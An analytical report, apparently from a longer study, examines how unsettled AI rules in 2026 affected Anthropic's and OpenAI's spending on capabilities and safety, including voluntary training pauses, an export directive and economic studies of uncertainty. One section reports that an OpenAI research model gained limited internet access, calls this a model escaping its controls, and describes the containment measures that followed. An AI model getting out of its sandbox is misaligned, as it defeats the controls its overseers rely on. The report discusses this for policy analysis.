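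Anthropic warned investors that the dispute could lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. Uncertainty about how the government will treat a developer can therefore make its customers wait, even if the developer goes ahead with its own plans.

The June 2026 export-control directive most clearly affected releases. Anthropic withdrew two models because of it, and OpenAI soon limited a release at the government's request. The effect on spending is harder to see because Anthropic's published accounts end on June 30, less than three weeks after the directive. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's revenue rose by 45% in the following quarter. He considers this disappointing for the company but attributes it to unpopular models, strong competition and Fable's data-retention problems.

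Capability research also continued to speed up. Anthropic let the evaluator METR examine its internal data from mid-August to late October and interview its staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). METR attributes much of the acceleration to help from AI.

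Outsiders cannot fully check this estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR also acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. But METR's conclusion would be hard to reconcile with a large slowdown after the June directive.

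Illinois passed its audit law and the EU postponed its high-risk duties in July, after the period covered by Anthropic's accounts. The Illinois audits start in 2028, so even a developer that plans to comply fully may have spent almost nothing on them.

In September, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, have independent auditors assess their controls, and have a board committee oversee the results. As Gan points out, the accord does not set an amount of compute for safety research. A company could therefore keep its promises while devoting the same share of its compute to safety as before.

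### Safety steps that no law required

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It had already announced a two-week pause of some training in August, as Axios reported. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the changes that followed. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The company has also introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for its next use. A model needs a review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

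On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

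Delays like these are a form of safety spending that doesn't appear in safety budgets. If a new model would earn $100 million a week, postponing it by six weeks could cost up to $600 million, more than the rough estimate above for six months of Anthropic's safety compute. Anthropic told investors in its S-1 that it had delayed releases and limited initial availability of models so that safety measures could keep up.

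Delaying training can postpone dangerous capabilities by much less than the length of the delay. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone them by a median of two to three days, about 5–7% of the delay. Smaller-scale research continues during that time, and Anthropic's rivals have not agreed to stop. The delay could still be worthwhile if Anthropic uses it to make the next model safer, a benefit the estimate does not measure.

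### Why the companies acted

The best explanation for OpenAI's autumn pause is an incident in which a model got onto the internet. The pause began after that incident, and the new restrictions on internet access address the same problem. OpenAI would have had reason to pause under any law, because a model that escapes its controls could damage the company's own systems. This explanation fits Anthropic less well, since Amodei said that no incident had prompted its delay.

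Principle may explain more of what Anthropic did. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people it affects. After the share sale, a company set up by Anthropic's founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters, so outside investors could not easily force the founders to put profit first. Anthropic also accepted a costly dispute with the Pentagon rather than drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

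But Anthropic's principles seem to depend on what its rivals do. Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as ruling out a slowdown by Anthropic alone, apart from letting outside evaluators in, and thinks the company plays down its willingness to make sacrifices for safety. Anthropic also says in the filing that it will lose to its rivals if it cannot use AI to speed up its AI research. In the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing dangerous capabilities, the company withdrew an earlier commitment not to release potentially unsafe models. It argued that the world could become less safe if one careful developer paused while others went ahead. The six-week delay goes somewhat further than these statements suggest.

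Reputation is another possible motive for the delay. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares in 2026, and it told investors that its safeguards were incomplete and that people had already got around them, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). Visibly improving security could reassure investors and customers. But a delay could also worry investors who care mainly about the next model, so a company concerned only with its share price might not have announced one.

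Expected rules could explain some of the same decisions. The June directive followed a report that Fable 5's safeguards could be bypassed, and Anthropic lists the return of export controls among its risks. Suppose another shutdown would cost the company $1 billion. Better misuse filters that cut the chance of one from 10% to 5% would be worth $50 million to Anthropic, even if no law required them. Pausing general releases until the filters improve fits this reasoning well.

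This would mainly be a response to the expected strictness of enforcement. If the government had announced that it would certainly block any model with weak filters, Anthropic would have had an even stronger reason to improve its filters. Uncertainty matters more if the companies hope to influence a future law. OpenAI's safety cases and Anthropic's outside evaluators could both become models for legislation, and Democrats' victories in November made new legislation more likely. But the companies would want safety cases and evaluators for other reasons too, and they have published nothing that shows how much each motive mattered.

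Unpredictable enforcement could also discourage some safety work. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that its public positions could lead to "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". The company mentions possible investigations, selective enforcement, and worse treatment in government contracts and in visa decisions for its staff. If speaking publicly about safety makes one developer a target, others could continue their safety research in private but would have less reason to support new laws or publish evidence of danger.

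Anthropic says it expects to continue its political advocacy. A risk warning is also weak evidence of how a company behaves, since companies list many risks partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits. The filing shows that Anthropic considers selective enforcement possible, but it doesn't show that Anthropic has changed its safety budget in response.

Even with clear rules, AI companies would still have some reason to spend too little on safety. Nolan reports that Anthropic warned the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. In that case, other people would bear much of the loss.

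### An experiment with managers

Yong Suk Lee, Benjamin Larsen, Michael Webb and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar ran an experiment with more than a thousand managers at American companies to test how news about AI rules affects their plans. They first described it in *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms' Behavior?* (2019).

The researchers randomly chose what each manager read about regulation. Some read about a possible general law on AI, some about rules from the agency that oversees their industry, and some about data privacy laws. Others read a reminder that existing laws, such as those on discrimination and accidents, already apply to AI. The managers then answered questions about how they would use AI and how they would divide a budget.

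Managers who had read about regulation planned to adopt AI in fewer parts of their business and gave more weight to ethical issues such as safety, privacy and bias. They shifted their planned budgets towards developing an AI strategy, which included dealing with those issues, and away from training employees to use AI and buying AI software.

These results match the expected effect of stricter rules, since spending moved away from using AI and towards managing its risks. They are weaker evidence about the effect of uncertainty, because reading about a possible law can make a manager expect stricter rules, feel less sure what the rules will be, or simply remember that regulation exists. The reminder about existing law, for example, could change the managers' plans without changing any rule. The experiment on Swiss managers by Dibiasi and colleagues tested uncertainty more directly, but it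 did not concern AI rules.

The managers were also choosing whether to use AI, not whether to build it. A shop that postpones buying a chatbot for a year loses much less to its rivals than a developer that postpones its next model. None of the managers had to spend real money, either. The experiment makes it plausible that news of regulation increases attention to safety, but frontier developers may change their capability spending much less than the managers changed their plans.

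### The AI Uncertainty Index

Reyes (2026), in *Uncertainty*, built a newspaper index of AI uncertainty from more than 34,000 AI-related articles in American, British and other European news outlets. The index measures the share of articles that discuss AI, the economy and uncertainty together, so it isn't limited to uncertainty about rules. It rose when OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, when President Biden signed an order on AI in October 2023, and when the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 appeared in January 2025.

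AI news often combines good news about productivity with new reasons for doubt. Reyes therefore adapted the method of Gavriilidis and colleagues, removing the part of the index that moved with general coverage of AI and the economy and using the rest only in months with a recorded AI development. The table shows the estimated effects on the American economy of a typical unexpected rise in AI uncertainty.

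| | Initial change | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Average hourly wages | About −0.1% | Stayed lower |
| Hours worked | Nearly −0.2% | Recovered after about ten months |
| Share prices | About −0.3% | Returned towards normal |
| Employment | Close to zero | Stayed close to normal |
| Industrial production | Slight fall | Returned towards normal |

Without the correction for good news, share prices appeared to rise when AI uncertainty increased. A study of AI rules could go wrong in the same way if it didn't separate uncertainty from hope for a lenient law.

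The index cannot show how unsettled rules affect AI developers, because it mostly measures uncertainty about what AI will do to the economy. An article about whether AI will replace accountants counts as much as one about whether Congress will require audits. The index rose after the 2023 order, so it includes some uncertainty about rules, but Reyes does not separate that from uncertainty about the economy. The results concern wages, hours and other measures of the whole economy, not investment by AI developers.

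Reyes thinks these effects have little to do with companies postponing investment. In his explanation, workers accept lower pay because their employers might automate their jobs, and employers cut hours before they dismiss anyone. His data end in April 2025, before almost all of the legal events described here.

### What a boom can hide

Gulen and Ion found that investment fell by about 8.7% on average when policy uncertainty doubled. If unsettled rules had reduced Anthropic's compute expense in the first half of 2026 by the same proportion, the company would have spent about $9.8 billion without the uncertainty instead of $8.9 billion, and its expense would have grown 4.2-fold instead of 3.8-fold. Nobody could detect that difference from the accounts, because nobody knows how fast spending would otherwise have grown. The boom shows that uncertainty did not stop capability investment, but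 uncertainty may still have reduced it moderately.

A shortage of chips could completely hide the effect of uncertain rules on spending. Anthropic says demand for its compute has historically exceeded the supply. If a developer wants $12 billion of compute but can get only $9 billion, doubts about future rules could reduce the amount it wants to $10 billion without changing what it spends. The effect would appear only once chips became easier to buy.

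The boom makes safety spending hard to interpret too. A company with 14 times as much revenue can afford more safety staff whatever it expects from Congress. More capable models also need stronger safeguards, so a company may spend more on safety and still be less safe than before. Neither a rise in safety spending nor a fall in its share would therefore show whether unsettled rules had encouraged or discouraged it.

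The energy and banking studies dealt with similar problems by comparing companies that faced different rules at the same time. But the leading American AI developers all sell in every state and deal with the same federal government, so there is no obvious unaffected group to compare them with. The June directive singled out one company, but it restricted only two models and lasted less than three weeks, which is too short to show much about its effect on the company's budget.
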